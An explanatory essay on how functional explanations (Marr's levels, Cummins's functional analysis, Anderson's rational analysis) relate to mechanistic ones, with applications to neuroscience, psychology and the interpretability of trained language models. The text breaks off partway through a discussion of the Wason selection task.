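# Functional and mechanistic explanation: how accounts of what a system is for guide the search for its internal causes

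## Two ways to explain what a system does

A functional explanation accounts for a behaviour or a part of a system by what it is for, meaning the problem it solves or the job it does for something larger. A mechanistic explanation accounts for the same thing by the parts inside the system, what they do and how they fit together. Biologists, psychologists and engineers use both, and philosophers of science have argued for decades about how the two are related.

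The vision scientist David Marr gave a standard illustration in *Vision* (1982), using the cash register at a supermarket checkout. Suppose someone wants to know why the register shows 7 after the cashier enters a 3 and a 4. One answer is that the register adds because addition is the right way to combine prices. Marr supports this with what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Someone who buys an item and then returns it should have spent zero. These are the mathematical rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr treats it as a theorem that together they define addition.

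The other answer describes how the machine works, without mentioning shoppers or bills. The register holds each price as a string of decimal digits. It adds the rightmost digits first, carries a 1 to the next column if the sum exceeds 9, and works leftward. Wires and transistors perform each step. A child adding on paper may follow the same steps, but different physical parts carry them out.

Marr's theorem is slightly too strong, because addition is not the only operation that satisfies all four rules. Another is to cube two prices, add the cubes and take the cube root of the result, which would make two one-dollar items cost about $1.26. Ruling this out requires a further constraint, for instance that any number of one-cent items should cost that number of cents. The problem matters little for building cash registers, but it shows that a functional explanation specifies what a system computes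 only as tightly as its constraints do.

### Purposes and mechanisms

Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, distinguish "purposive" explanation, more often called "functional", from "mechanistic" explanation. For them, purposive explanation identifies the problem that a phenomenon solves, as when a biologist explains that hearts pump blood or that nests shelter eggs. People do something similar when they explain a friend's behaviour by what the friend wants and believes. Mechanistic explanation analyses internal causal structure. Chater and Oaksford complained that cognitive science had relied so heavily on mechanistic explanation that the mind had come to look like a collection of arbitrary devices with arbitrary limitations.

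The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines mechanistic explanation more fully, in terms of a system's component parts, their activities, and the organisation in space and time through which they jointly produce what the system does. People tend to overlook organisation. The weight of a sandpile does not depend on how its grains are arranged, but a mantel clock will probably stop if two of its parts are swapped. The entry also distinguishes two things people may want to know when they ask for a mechanism. One is how a capacity came about, such as how children develop the ability to recall past episodes. The other is what the capacity consists of once it exists, such as which parts are at work when an adult stores an episode and how they are arranged. The cash register answer about digits and wires is of the second, constitutive kind, as are most of the mechanistic explanations that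 researchers look for in brains and neural networks.

Predicting a system's behaviour well does not show that someone has found its mechanism. A sailor can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer's fall does not explain the storm. Functional accounts can likewise predict behaviour very well without describing what happens inside the system.

### What "function" can mean

The word "function" covers several ideas, and a heart is enough to separate them.

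A causal-role function is what a part contributes now to some capacity of the whole. The philosopher Robert Cummins developed this account in the 1970s. The heart's causal-role function in circulation is to pump. A part's function depends on which capacity the researcher picks. The heart also thumps, so relative to the body's capacity to make sounds, its function is to make noise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Cummins accepted that consequence and held that no objective line separates genuine functions from other effects.

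A part's selected-effect function is the past effect that led selection, or a similar process, to keep the part. Ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and reproduce. The thumping sound gave them no such advantage. On this account, pumping is the heart's function and the sound is a by-product, even when a doctor is interested in the sound.

Function can also mean the best solution to a problem. In an optimality explanation, a researcher states a problem and some limits, works out the best solution within those limits, and compares it with the real system. For the heart, a physiologist might work out which heart rate delivers a required flow of blood with the least energy. The psychologist John Anderson's method of rational analysis applies the same idea to minds, predicting behaviour from a goal and an environment.

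A part can have a causal role without having been selected for it. An artificial heart has a causal role in circulation but no history of natural selection. If the environment changed so that small bodies suddenly helped animals to survive, smallness would be useful at once, but it would take generations before selection had favoured anything for being small. Selection also does not guarantee the best design. The vertebrate eye has a blind spot, which the octopus eye lacks, because no series of useful intermediate forms led from the early vertebrate layout to one without it. So a surgeon who shows that circulation stops when the heart stops has good evidence about the heart's causal role, but rather little about why hearts exist or whether they could be better.

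In mathematics, a function is a mapping that assigns a value to each input. This definition doesn't include a purpose, and it is the one the philosopher Frances Egan uses in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (2017). On Egan's account, a physical device computes addition if someone can pair its states with numbers so that the states paired with *n* and *m* cause the state paired with *n* + *m*. This condition leaves out what the addition is for. Egan shows why that matters with an example from early vision. Marr proposed that the visual system applies a particular mathematical filter (the Laplacian of a Gaussian), which smooths the image on the retina and measures how brightness changes across it. Computing this would help an animal see only in some environments. It helps in ours because sharp changes in brightness that show up at several scales at once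 correspond to real boundaries in the scene, such as changes of depth or lighting. Which function a system computes is therefore a separate question from what the computation is for, and answering the second question requires facts about the world outside the system.

### Marr's levels and Tinbergen's questions

Marr generalised the cash register example into a scheme with three levels. At the computational level, the analyst works out what a system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. At the level of representation and algorithm, the analyst specifies how the system encodes its inputs and outputs and what steps it uses to get from one to the other. At the level of implementation, the analyst describes how those steps are physically realised.

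Marr describes the levels as only loosely coupled, so a choice at one level leaves several options open at the next. The number thirty-seven can be written as 37, 100101 or XXXVII, and the choice matters because multiplication is easy in decimal or binary notation but hard in Roman numerals. Even with the notation fixed, several algorithms may do the same job, one faster, another more tolerant of errors in the data. The number of levels can also vary. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, an earlier working paper (Marr, 1976), has four levels instead of three, with a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms.

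Marr thought that the computational level deserved more attention than it got, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. The shape of a feather makes no sense without aerodynamics. But Marr's own work also shows that a sound computational theory can leave the algorithm open. With Tomaso Poggio, Marr proposed an algorithm by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes to recover depth. By Marr's account, experiments on human perception proved that the brain does not use it. The pair then proposed a second algorithm, which fitted the evidence much better, without changing the computational theory. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) raises the possibility that AI models and people likewise solve the same task with different representations, algorithms or search strategies.

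Functional explanation belongs to the "why" half of Marr's computational level. The "what" half is a function in Egan's mathematical sense. The two lower levels supply the mechanistic explanation, and usually both are needed, because an algorithm lists operations without specifying which parts perform them. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, describe the computational level as a perspective on how a mechanism works in its broader environment, which determines the computations the mechanism needs to perform. They treat Marr's levels as levels of analysis, not of organisation, so the computational level is not a large object built out of the lower ones.

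In an older scheme from biology, the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen (1963) set out four distinct questions to ask about any animal behaviour. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) applied them to machines, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) restated them for researchers who study the insides of neural networks.

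| Question | Animal vision | A trained network | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Sight helps an animal find food and avoid danger | What purpose the behaviour serves, and why some features of models win out over others | Functional |
| Mechanism | The lens focuses light on the retina | Which internal operations cause the behaviour | Mechanistic, about how the system works now |
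| Development | Neurons need light in order to wire the eye to the brain | How data, architecture and training gave the network its behaviour | Causal history of one individual |
| Evolution | The early layout of the vertebrate eye left it with a blind spot | Which market forces and technical trends shaped the models that people build | Causal history of a lineage |

Marr's scheme has no place for development or evolution, and He and colleagues note that his levels do not map directly onto Tinbergen's questions, although Al-Shawaf, in *Levels of Analysis and Explanatory Progress in Psychology* (2024), has tried to integrate them. Tinbergen's questions also overlap somewhat, since selected-effect functions fall under both function and evolution. Taborsky (2014) argues that the scheme has been influential for fifty years partly because people misunderstood what Tinbergen's article was meant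 to do. He and colleagues classify training as development, but they also describe an approach that starts from the training task as the more "evolutionary" way to study a language model. Training does seem to fit both categories, because it is the only development a network undergoes and also the process that keeps some internal arrangements and removes others.

### Trained networks

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a long chain of arithmetic. It multiplies and adds them using other numbers called weights, with simple nonlinear steps in between. Engineers choose the layout of the chain, called the architecture, but training sets the weights, of which a large network has billions.

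Training uses data to adjust a network so that it improves on some quantity, called the training objective. For a language model, the data are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the main objective is to predict the next token accurately. Error, or loss, is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and becomes large as it approaches 0. The weights start out roughly random. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss on a batch of text, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. After a very large number of these steps, the network predicts text well.

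A network's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, vary with the input. The weights correspond loosely to the wiring of a brain and the activations to its momentary activity.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in its input and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its results to the vectors instead of replacing them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and early layers affect later ones through it. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and brings in information from those positions in those proportions. These proportions are called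 attention weights, a misleading name because they are activations and change with every input. Other components process each position separately, and at the end the network turns the last vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Language models are unusually good systems for studying how functional and mechanistic explanations relate. Their training objective is known because people wrote it, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from it for this reason in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Neuroscientists, as He and colleagues point out, have to reverse-engineer something like an objective for each brain region. A researcher who has a model's weights can also read any activation, overwrite it in the middle of a computation and see what happens to the output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes such interventions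 as the way to learn what a part contributes causally. Outsiders can't intervene in this way on the closed models of the leading companies, so they have to rely on behaviour, much as psychologists did before they could record from brains.

Yet nobody designed the algorithm. Rahwan and colleagues observe that the code that sets up and trains a network can be simple, but the result is so complex that its makers find it hard to interpret, even with access to every number in it. The whole network could be written out as a single formula, but according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, that formula alone would be useless for explaining what the network does in a specific context. Knowing the objective also has limits, because language models have abilities far beyond what "predict the next token" would suggest, and developers usually train chat models on other objectives after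 the prediction stage.

A functional explanation can predict how a system will behave without showing how it produces that behaviour. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, whose work Ku and colleagues summarise, reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. They tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on counting the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. A reliable counting procedure would not produce this gap, so the result supports reasoning from the training objective. But it doesn't show how the network gets from the list to the answer. The network might favour 30 because it counts approximately and then settles on a common number nearby, or because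 it guesses from the look of the list without counting at all.

McCoy's explanation might become mechanistic if someone filled in the parts, or it might be a different sort of answer that would stand whatever the parts turned out to be. If it can be converted, something has to guide the conversion, because there are far too many candidate mechanisms to try them all. McCoy and colleagues expect facts about the environment to narrow the range of plausible algorithms, and facts about the physical system to limit which algorithms it could run. A functional account may also be no more than a plausible purpose that nobody has tested against rival accounts. Chater and Oaksford have this worry about explanations that trace modern behaviour to the needs of hunter-gatherers, because little is known in detail about the problems those societies faced. Whoever trained a network has its objective and data,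 and can check whether the network ever faced the supposed problem.

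## Whether a functional analysis is an unfinished description of a mechanism

Philosophers of psychology have argued over whether a functional account becomes a mechanistic one once someone fills in the parts. Most of the argument concerns functional analysis, which explains a complicated capacity by breaking it into simpler ones. For example, the heart's pumping helps explain how the circulatory system moves food, oxygen and waste around. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) proposed this kind of explanation and rejected the then common view that giving a thing's function explains why the thing is there. The body's need for circulation doesn't explain why vertebrates have hearts, since an artificial pump would meet the same need.

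The analyst breaks a capacity of a whole system into simpler ones and states how the system organises their exercise. Cummins calls this organisation a program, meaning anything one could draw as a flow chart. The analysis succeeds if exercising the simpler capacities according to the program amounts to exercising the original one. On an assembly line, perhaps no single worker could build the product, but each can do one task, and the line builds the product because of how the tasks fit together.

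Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), mentions the capacity to multiply 27 by 32. Written out in full, the school method goes like this:

1. Multiply 7 by 2 to get 14. Write 4 and carry 1.
2. Multiply 2 by 2 to get 4, and add the carried 1 to get 5. The first row is 54.
3. Multiply 7 by 3 to get 21. Write 1 and carry 2.
4. Multiply 2 by 3 to get 6, and add the carried 2 to get 8. The second row is 81, moved one place to the left to make 810.
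5. Add the rows column by column: 4 + 0 = 4, 5 + 1 = 6, and 8 on its own. The answer is 864.

To do long multiplication, a person only needs to know the multiplication table, add small numbers, carry digits and keep columns straight. The same steps repeat for longer numbers, so a flow chart with a few boxes and loops covers numbers of any length.

Some analyses of this form are hardly worth having. Someone could explain the noise a circulatory system makes by the noises of its parts, but Cummins thought this nearly pointless, because the parts do much the same thing as the whole and their organisation explains hardly anything. An analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are far less sophisticated than the original one, or different in kind, because the explanation then depends more on the program.

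None of the five steps mentions a part of the person. The whole person multiplies 7 by 2, just as the whole cook stirs, and as far as anyone knows no component of the brain can do the multiplication by itself. Cummins concluded that functional analysis constrains the division of a system into parts only very indirectly. But he also held that the analysis must eventually end in capacities that can be explained by the system's make-up. Otherwise there is no reason to think that the analyst has found how this person multiplies rather than one possible way to multiply.

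### The mechanism-sketch argument

Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argued that functional analyses are mechanism sketches. Carl Craver had earlier used this term for an incomplete model of a mechanism, one that describes some of the parts, activities or organisation and leaves gaps for the rest. Filler words such as "process", "control" or "regulate" often mark the gaps. The argument runs roughly as follows:

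1. Sub-capacities and structure constrain each other. A sub-capacity that really contributes to the whole must belong to particular components or arrangements of components, and the components a system has limit which sub-capacities it can have.
2. A functional analysis leaves out some structural aspects of those components, such as what they are and where they are.
3. An account of a mechanism that leaves such things out is a mechanism sketch.
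4. So functional analyses are mechanism sketches, and each becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone supplies the missing aspects.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about mutual constraint. A machine could multiply 27 by 32 using the school method, or it could add 27 thirty-two times. Both procedures give 864, and both give the right answer to every other problem. Piccinini and Craver hold that asking which procedure the machine follows is already asking about its components and what they do. On their view, an analyst who ignores that question can predict the machine's answers but not explain them.

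Behaviour can distinguish the two machines better than this suggests. Cummins points out that the adding machine takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, while the time the school method takes depends on how many digits the multiplier has. Timing wouldn't be decisive, because another machine could use the school method and delay its answers to imitate the adding machine, though very large numbers might still reveal the difference. So it seems too strong to say that only structural evidence can favour one functional analysis over another. But rival analyses still differ in what they imply about the inside of the machine.

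Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, separates three theses in Piccinini and Craver's position. The first, No Distinctness, is that functional analyses and mechanistic explanations are of the same kind. The second, Integration, is that functional analysis is a variety of mechanistic explanation. The third, Subordination, is that it is an unsatisfactory variety because it omits details that matter.

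According to No Distinctness, the flow chart and the circuit diagram of a pocket calculator explain the calculator in the same general way. According to Integration, the flow chart is a circuit diagram with the circuits left out. Subordination adds that this omission makes the flow chart a worse explanation. Someone can accept one of these theses without accepting the others. Barberis accepts No Distinctness in a minimal sense, on the ground that both kinds of explanation work through idealised models, but denies that mechanists can hold all three.

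### Objections about structure and parts

Jerry Fodor argued in the 1970s that very different physical systems can share a psychological description, and Cummins thought so too. When most of the explanation lies in the program, the physical facts underneath matter less, and a person and a machine may solve a problem in ways that have substantially the same explanation. This is not plausible for a bell and a synthesizer that make similar sounds, because explaining the bell's sound doesn't require a sophisticated account of how capacities are organised. If one functional analysis fits many mechanisms, it may seem odd to call it an unfinished description of any of them.

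Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 that generalisations across different mechanisms are less reliable than they look. For example, "jade" names two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and what is true of samples of one may not be true of the other. But mechanists don't need so strong a claim, because an incomplete description usually fits many things. "A vehicle with four wheels" partially describes both a bus and a car. Multiple realisability therefore seems compatible with Integration. It does show that the description of the school method can be completed in more than one way, since filling in the parts for a child and for a calculator would produce different explanations.

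Fodor's followers also wanted psychology to be autonomous, and the two sides disagree about this less than they seem to. As Barberis notes, Piccinini and Craver accept that psychologists can choose which phenomena to explain, which experiments to run and which concepts to use. They deny only that psychologists can ignore what neuroscientists discover about structure.

Egan has a different reason for doubting that a good explanation must match a system's components. The mechanist David Kaplan requires the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to the mechanism's components or to their activities and organisation. He also requires the dependencies among the variables to correspond to causal relations among the components. Egan's counterexample is a model that explains how people can hold their eyes still at an arbitrary position for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness. In the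 model, an integrator adds up past movement signals to keep track of where the eyes are pointing. Egan argues that the numbers in such a model may correspond to states of a whole network of neurons rather than to components of that network.

On Egan's view, the model still has some explanatory value because mathematicians understand integration well and the model predicts what the system will do in conditions nobody has tried. Zipser and Andersen built a three-layer artificial network that combines the direction of the eyes with a target's position on the retina to locate the target relative to the body. Kaplan denies that it explains how the brain does this, partly because nobody can match its middle layer to particular neurons. Egan points out that, under Kaplan's requirement, a theory of reaching that relies on this network would not count as an explanation either, and that a gap at any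 lower level seems to threaten the explanations at every level above it.

Even so, Egan grants that a complete computational explanation would specify how physical states map onto numbers. The disagreement is about whether an account explains anything before someone supplies that mapping, and whether the mapped states must belong to separate parts. The mathematical function, like Marr's computational level, also does not specify the steps, and both multiplying machines compute the same function.

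Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011), holds that many good psychological models are not sketches, meaning descriptions that more detail would complete. One example is JIM, Hummel and Biederman's seven-layer model of visual object recognition. JIM takes a line drawing, detects its corners, axes of symmetry and filled regions, and uses these to determine which simple solids (blocks, cylinders, cones) make up the object and how they fit together. It then produces a best guess about what the object is. Like people, JIM recognizes objects well in mirror images and at different sizes, but does worse when the image is rotated in the picture plane.

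Yet Weiskopf doubts that anyone will find seven matching stages in the brain. There may be no separate maps for corners, axes and regions, and the work of one layer may be spread over several areas. JIM also makes distant cells fire in step through links that carry signals at infinite speed, an assumption Hummel and Biederman themselves called incorrect. Adding more detail about the brain would not make such a link correspond to a part of the brain.

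Stuart Glennan, who counts models like this as mechanistic, allows that their parts may be complex and widely distributed. Weiskopf answers that if a process spread across much of the cortex can count as a part, it is unclear what the word "mechanism" still excludes. His worry is fair, but Craver's tests for a real part partly answer it. A real part has a stable cluster of properties, can be detected by several independent methods, can be manipulated by researchers, and occurs under normal conditions. Weiskopf thinks that elements of psychological models can pass all four tests, and concludes that the tests are not specifically about mechanisms. One could equally conclude that a distributed element that passes them is part of a mechanism. The infinitely fast links don't pass. They look like placeholders, since Weiskopf agrees that something in the brain does the job they stand for, although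 Hummel and Biederman expected to keep them in later versions of the model.

### Objections about what an explanation needs

Hardly anyone disagrees with mechanists if they require only that some parts or other carry out the sub-capacities. But requiring every explanation to name those parts would exclude explanations that seem perfectly good. Lawrence Shapiro (2017) offers an example, which Rumana (2025) examines in detail in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*. In the 1960s Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and, after a delay, a test number. He asked them to pull one of two levers to indicate whether the test number had been on the list.

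Suppose the list has four numbers and people check them one at a time, stopping at a match. They will make 2.5 comparisons on average when the test number is on the list and four when it isn't, so "yes" answers should come sooner than "no" answers. According to Rumana's account of the results, they didn't come sooner. Sternberg inferred that people check the whole list before they answer. This explains, without reference to neurons, why "yes" answers take as long as they do.

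Rumana concedes the point and restricts the mechanism-sketch argument to complete explanations of individual events. The order of operations may be enough to explain why a response took this long and not less, but a complete explanation of one person's response has to include everything that made a difference to it, and the parts certainly did. The narrower argument is easier to defend but less interesting to psychologists, who mostly want to know how people in general search their memories.

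Barberis objects to the idea that leaving out structure makes an explanation worse, using the example of lateral inhibition, in which light receptors dampen their neighbours' activity. Suppose each receptor's output is the light it receives minus a fifth of what each of its two neighbours receives, and a long row of receptors gets light of brightness 10 on the left and 5 on the right. Well inside the bright half, the output is 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. The last receptor before the border has one dimmer neighbour, so its output is 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. Just past the border the output is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, and further into the dark half it is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. The row therefore exaggerates the border, with an extra-bright stripe on the bright side and an extra-dark stripe on the dark side. People see such stripes, called Mach bands.

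The eyes of horseshoe crabs and vertebrates both use lateral inhibition, although the crab's compound eye consists of fairly simple repeated units and the vertebrate retina has several layers and many more types of cell. A precise model of the crab's eye would miss what the two have in common. Barberis supports this with a result from Matthewson and Weisberg (2008). Any description picks out a set of models, and a more precise version of it picks out only some of them, so it applies to fewer possible systems.

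This puts mechanists in a dilemma. If they value generality, a functional analysis that omits detail to be more general need not be defective, and Subordination is false. If they don't, functional analysts and mechanists are working to different standards, and Barberis argues that Integration is then false. The case against Subordination is persuasive, especially since Craver accepts that a very abstract computational diagram of the hippocampus can explain something. The case against Integration is weaker, because explanations of the same kind can serve different purposes, just as road maps and hiking maps do.

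*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* (2020) also objects to how Piccinini and Craver argue that functional analyses are mechanism sketches. Their conclusion is about what psychologists actually do, but their reasons concern what a good explanation ought to include. Even if every functional analysis should be a mechanism sketch, it doesn't follow that every one is. The paper proposes testing the claim historically, by checking whether cognitive psychologists have gradually replaced functional terms with names for neural structures. Stinson had already described cases from research on attention and memory in which this did not happen. The paper does not take them to refute the claim, since psychologists may intend to refer to neural structures without naming them. The objection seems right about psychology as people practise it, but it matters less for whether someone could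 turn a functional analysis into a mechanistic explanation, because that doesn't depend on what the psychologist intended.

Rumana accepts the restricted argument as it applies to parts, but thinks functional analysis may still be distinct because it involves tasks. In Sternberg's experiment, ink marks form digits, the digits stand for numbers, the test number is or isn't on the list, and the instructions make one lever the correct one to pull. None of this happens inside the participant. To explain how people get the answer right, a psychologist has to show how the steps inside them correspond to these facts outside them. Even a complete description of the mechanism would cover only the steps inside.

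Rumana argues only that functional analysis is distinct from mechanistic explanation if tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them. The argument gives no reason to think mechanists have missed anything to someone who believes that a system's task is whatever it does, or whatever selection favoured it for doing. The condition is at least plausible for arithmetic. The right answer to 27 × 32 is 864 whatever a particular calculator displays, and we have to rely on that fact to call the calculator faulty.

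### What counts as an explanation of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, mainly by examining their weights and activations. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field using something like the mechanists' standard. On their definition, its explanations must be causal-mechanistic, which means they trace how causes inside a network lead to its output. The explanations must also concern the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, and be falsifiable.

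A flow chart inferred from a network's answers does not yet meet this standard. McCoy's account of why GPT-4 counts to 30 better than to 29 is even further from meeting it. The account derives behaviour from the training objective, much as an optimality explanation would, and doesn't break any capacity into simpler ones, so the mechanism-sketch argument does not apply to it. To get a sketch with gaps to fill, someone would first have to propose a functional analysis into sub-capacities, such as rough counting followed by the choice of a common number.

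Williams and colleagues (2025) argue that behavioural study belongs to the discovery of mechanisms. The two multiplying machines support this view, since timing alone gave good evidence about which method each one used. Timing would be less useful with a transformer that doesn't write out its working, because it passes every token through the same number of layers whether the problem is easy or hard. Mistakes can provide evidence instead. A network that used the school method on 27 × 32 and sometimes failed to carry would give answers such as 854 or 664, which are too low by exactly 10 and 200. A network that estimated the answer would probably make less systematic mistakes. Neither pattern would prove anything about the network's parts, but either would give a researcher something specific to look for.

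This is compatible with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. Their standard applies to a finished explanation, and researchers can use any evidence while developing one.

### Matching sub-capacities to parts

To turn the school-method analysis into a mechanistic explanation of a network, a researcher would have to match each sub-capacity with something inside the network. For example, one group of units might hold the 1 carried after 7 × 2 = 14. Finding units whose activity rises whenever there is something to carry would be a start, but the network might not use that activity to compute the answer.

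The pairing therefore has to hold up when the researcher intervenes on the network. Suppose the researcher runs the network on 27 × 32 and overwrites the activations of those units with the values they take during 23 × 32, where 3 × 2 = 6 leaves nothing to carry. If the network uses the school method and the pairing is right, the first row becomes 44 instead of 54, and the final answer changes from 864 to 854. This prediction is demanding because 854 is not the right answer to either problem (23 × 32 is 736), and merely damaging something the network needs could produce almost any wrong answer. The same intervention should work on many other problems and leave the carried 2 in the second row unchanged, and comparable changes to unrelated units should not have the same effect.

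The units can be scattered across the network, as Weiskopf expects of many functions in the brain, provided that the researcher can change what they hold without disturbing much else. The pairing also has to be reasonably simple, since formal results show that almost any algorithm can appear to fit a network if the pairing is complicated enough.

The search might also fail, because a network could answer 864 every time without containing anything that behaves like a carried digit. The five steps would still be a correct analysis of how to multiply, but they would not describe how this network does it, and adding detail would not fix that.

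## Deriving behaviour from a goal and an environment

Optimality explanations start by asking what a system ought to do, which is possible without knowing which parts to look for inside it. In a 1990 book, John Anderson turned them into a method for studying minds, called rational analysis. He had already built detailed models of mental mechanisms, but many different mechanisms fitted the data. Researchers could not tell from the experiments of the time which mechanism was right, whereas they could inspect the environment more easily.

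The method has six steps:

1. Specify the goals of the system.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system is adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about the system's computational limits.
4. Work out the best behaviour, given the goals, the environment and the limits.
5. Compare this behaviour with the evidence.
6. Revise the theory and repeat.

The method does not depend on whether the system became well adapted through evolution or learning. Evidence about behaviour is supposed to enter only at step 5, but at step 6 an analyst whose prediction fails can keep adjusting the goal or the environment until the prediction matches the behaviour. A rational analysis is therefore much more convincing if somebody has measured the environment separately, or changed it to see whether behaviour changes too. Researchers have done both for memory.

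### Why memories fade

Anderson and Milson argued in 1989 that forgetting may be useful, whereas psychologists have usually attributed it to faults in storage or retrieval. What a reader knows about Iraq will probably help with the next sentence of an article if Iraq was mentioned one sentence ago, but probably not if the last mention was several days ago. A good memory would therefore keep recently used items easy to retrieve and let others be forgotten.

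Chater and Oaksford take this case through the six steps. The goal is to make each item in memory as available as the person is likely to need it to be. The environment fixes the need-probability, *p*, which is the chance that the person will need the item now, given when and how often it came up before. As for limits, Anderson assumes only that memory checks items one at a time and that each check has the same cost, *C*. If retrieving a needed item brings a gain *G*, checking an item is worth *pG* on average, and the search should stop when

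*pG* < *C*.

Most of Anderson's analysis goes into estimating *p*, and it draws on models of library loans. Suppose a librarian knows that books typically get *v* loans in *b* days, and that one particular book has had *n* loans in *t* days. If readers' interest in the book never changes, a reasonable estimate of its daily rate of loans is (*v* + *n*)/(*b* + *t*). To invent some numbers, let *v* = 1 and *b* = 10. A book with four loans in its first 10 days then has an estimated rate of 5/20, or 0.25 loans a day. If nobody borrows it again, the estimate falls to 0.1 after 40 days and to 0.05 after 90. It falls quickly at first and then slowly, because the elapsed time is in the denominator. Anderson's full version also lets interest fade, and it leads to a power function:

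*p* = *At*^(−*k*),

where *t* is the time since the person last met the item and *A* and *k* are constants.

As another invented example, let *A* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.8, with time in days. The chance of needing the item is then 50% after one day, 29% after two, 10.5% after a week and 6% after a fortnight. If the cost of checking an item is a tenth of the item's value (*C*/*G* = 0.1), the item stops being worth looking for once 0.5*t*^(−0.8) drops below 0.1, which happens when *t* passes 5^(1.25), or about 7.5 days. Doubling the item's value would extend this to nearly 18 days.

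With a power function, each doubling of the time multiplies *p* by the same factor, here 0.57, so a graph of log *p* against log *t* is a straight line. Radioactive decay and many other processes are exponential instead, losing the same fraction every day. An exponential curve that matched the first two values above would be below 2% after a week.

The stopping rule alone implies that an item stays available for a week or so and then abruptly becomes unavailable. To predict gradual forgetting, the analyst also has to assume that the chance of recalling an item follows its need-probability. Recall should then fall as a power function of time, and in many experiments it does. The analysis also predicts the effects of practice and of spacing. If someone's last two encounters with an item were ten days apart, the need-probability should peak ten days after the second one, and memory experiments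 have found a matching effect.

This argument depends on real environments behaving like libraries. Lael Schooler tested this with *New York Times* headlines and found that the probability of a headline mentioning Saddam Hussein fell as a power function of the number of days since the last mention. Anderson and Schooler found similar curves in the speech that parents address to children. Headlines are only a rough stand-in for everything a person might need to remember, but nobody chose them to fit data about memory.

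R. B. Anderson (a different Anderson) and colleagues went further and changed the environment. Participants memorised strings of digits and held them in mind for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds. Only some trials ended with a test, and the experimenters varied how often a test followed each delay, so for some participants a string was more likely to be needed after a long delay than a short one. The forgetting curves shifted towards the new need-probabilities but didn't match them exactly. Chater and Oaksford call the shift striking because the mechanistic accounts of memory at the time did not predict it. The imperfect match may come from processing limits, such as the capacity of short-term memory.

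Researchers also dispute whether forgetting follows a power law. Most published curves average many people, and averaging can change a curve's shape. Suppose one person forgets half of what remains each day and another forgets a tenth. Both forget exponentially, but their average drops by 30% on the first day, 24% on the second and only about 10% on the ninth, because the fast forgetter soon has almost nothing left to forget. The average therefore slows down as a power function does, although each person forgets a constant fraction every day. Defenders of the power law replied that individual curves follow it too, and in 1999 Chater and Oaksford still described the question as controversial. If the critics are right, Anderson's derivation fits a pattern that exists only in averages. The digit experiment's main result, that the curves moved, would still hold because it doesn't depend on their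 exact shape.

### Which cards to turn over

Rational analysis has also had some success with reasoning, where people's behaviour looks much less sensible. In Peter Wason's selection task, an experimenter shows people four cards marked A, K, 2 and 7 and tells them that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter asks which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with an A also has a 2.

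Only a card with an A on one side and no 2 on the other would break the rule. The A and the 7 could each be such a card, but the K and the 2 can't be, whatever is on their backs, so the logical choice is A and 7. As few as 4% of participants choose it. The most common choice is A and 2, at 46%, followed by A alone, at 33%. Many psychologists took this as evidence that people are irrational.

Chater and Oaksford think people are solving a different problem. Their example is the rule that if a saucepan falls, it clangs. Someone in the next room who hears a clang has good reason to look for a fallen saucepan. Someone who hears no clang could also go and check, and would refute the rule by finding a fallen one, but saucepans rarely fall, so the trip would almost certainly be wasted. Looking behind the 2 is like checking after a clang, and looking behind the 7 is like checking after silence.

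The formal version measures how much each card is expected to reduce uncertainty. Participants start out thinking it equally likely that the rule holds and that letters and numbers are unrelated, which is one bit of uncertainty, as with a fair coin. A card's expected information gain is one bit minus the average uncertainty left after turning it over.

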